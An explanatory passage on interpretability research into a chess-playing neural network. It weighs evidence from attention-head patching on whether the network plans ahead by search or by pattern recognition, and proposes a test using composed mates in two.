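The signs of future moves have two main interpretations. One is that the network has learned to search, so it works out what would happen after several candidate moves and compares the results. The other is that it has learned patterns that include what comes next. In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6, for example, the network might recognise the pattern and represent h4 because the rook's move there is part of it. Cruz writes that we cannot determine from the results whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

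Some evidence suggests that the network calculates in a general way. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads that roughly follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. For each puzzle, they took the heads that match the piece moving on the third ply and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. In 60% of the puzzles longer than three plies, this lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. The network seems to work out what the piece could do from its new square, which would also be useful in unfamiliar positions.

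Other results fit pattern recognition better than search. The signs of look-ahead are strongest when the opponent's reply is a capture on the square the solver has just moved to, which leaves little need to consider other replies. Patching also shows almost no separate role for the squares of the opponent's moves, although a search has to take those moves into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the replies in their puzzles are so obvious.

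The two interpretations predict different accuracy curves. If the network has learned a search, its accuracy should drop most at the depth where internal signs of look-ahead fade, around the seventh ply in Cruz's results. The drop should occur at about the same depth for common and rare patterns. Among puzzles of equal length, those with several plausible replies should be harder because the network has more lines to compare.

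If the network anticipates patterns, accuracy should depend more on how common the pattern is in training. The network might solve a familiar mate in five more reliably than an unfamiliar mate in two, and most of the decline with depth should disappear among equally familiar puzzles. Overriding could lower accuracy on short puzzles under either interpretation, so missed mates in two do not show which one is correct.

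BT4's results on forced mates don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Its accuracy falls most between mates in three and mates in four, where the solution reaches the seventh ply, but long mates are also rarer in training.

Composed mates in two would be a better test, especially with patching. Black's replies often allow different checkmates, so the third ply has several possible destination squares. Researchers could patch each square separately and measure the effect on the first move. If the network had checked every defence, making any one of the checkmates fail should lower the probability of the first move. If it had only anticipated one familiar line, most of the effect should come from that line's destination square.
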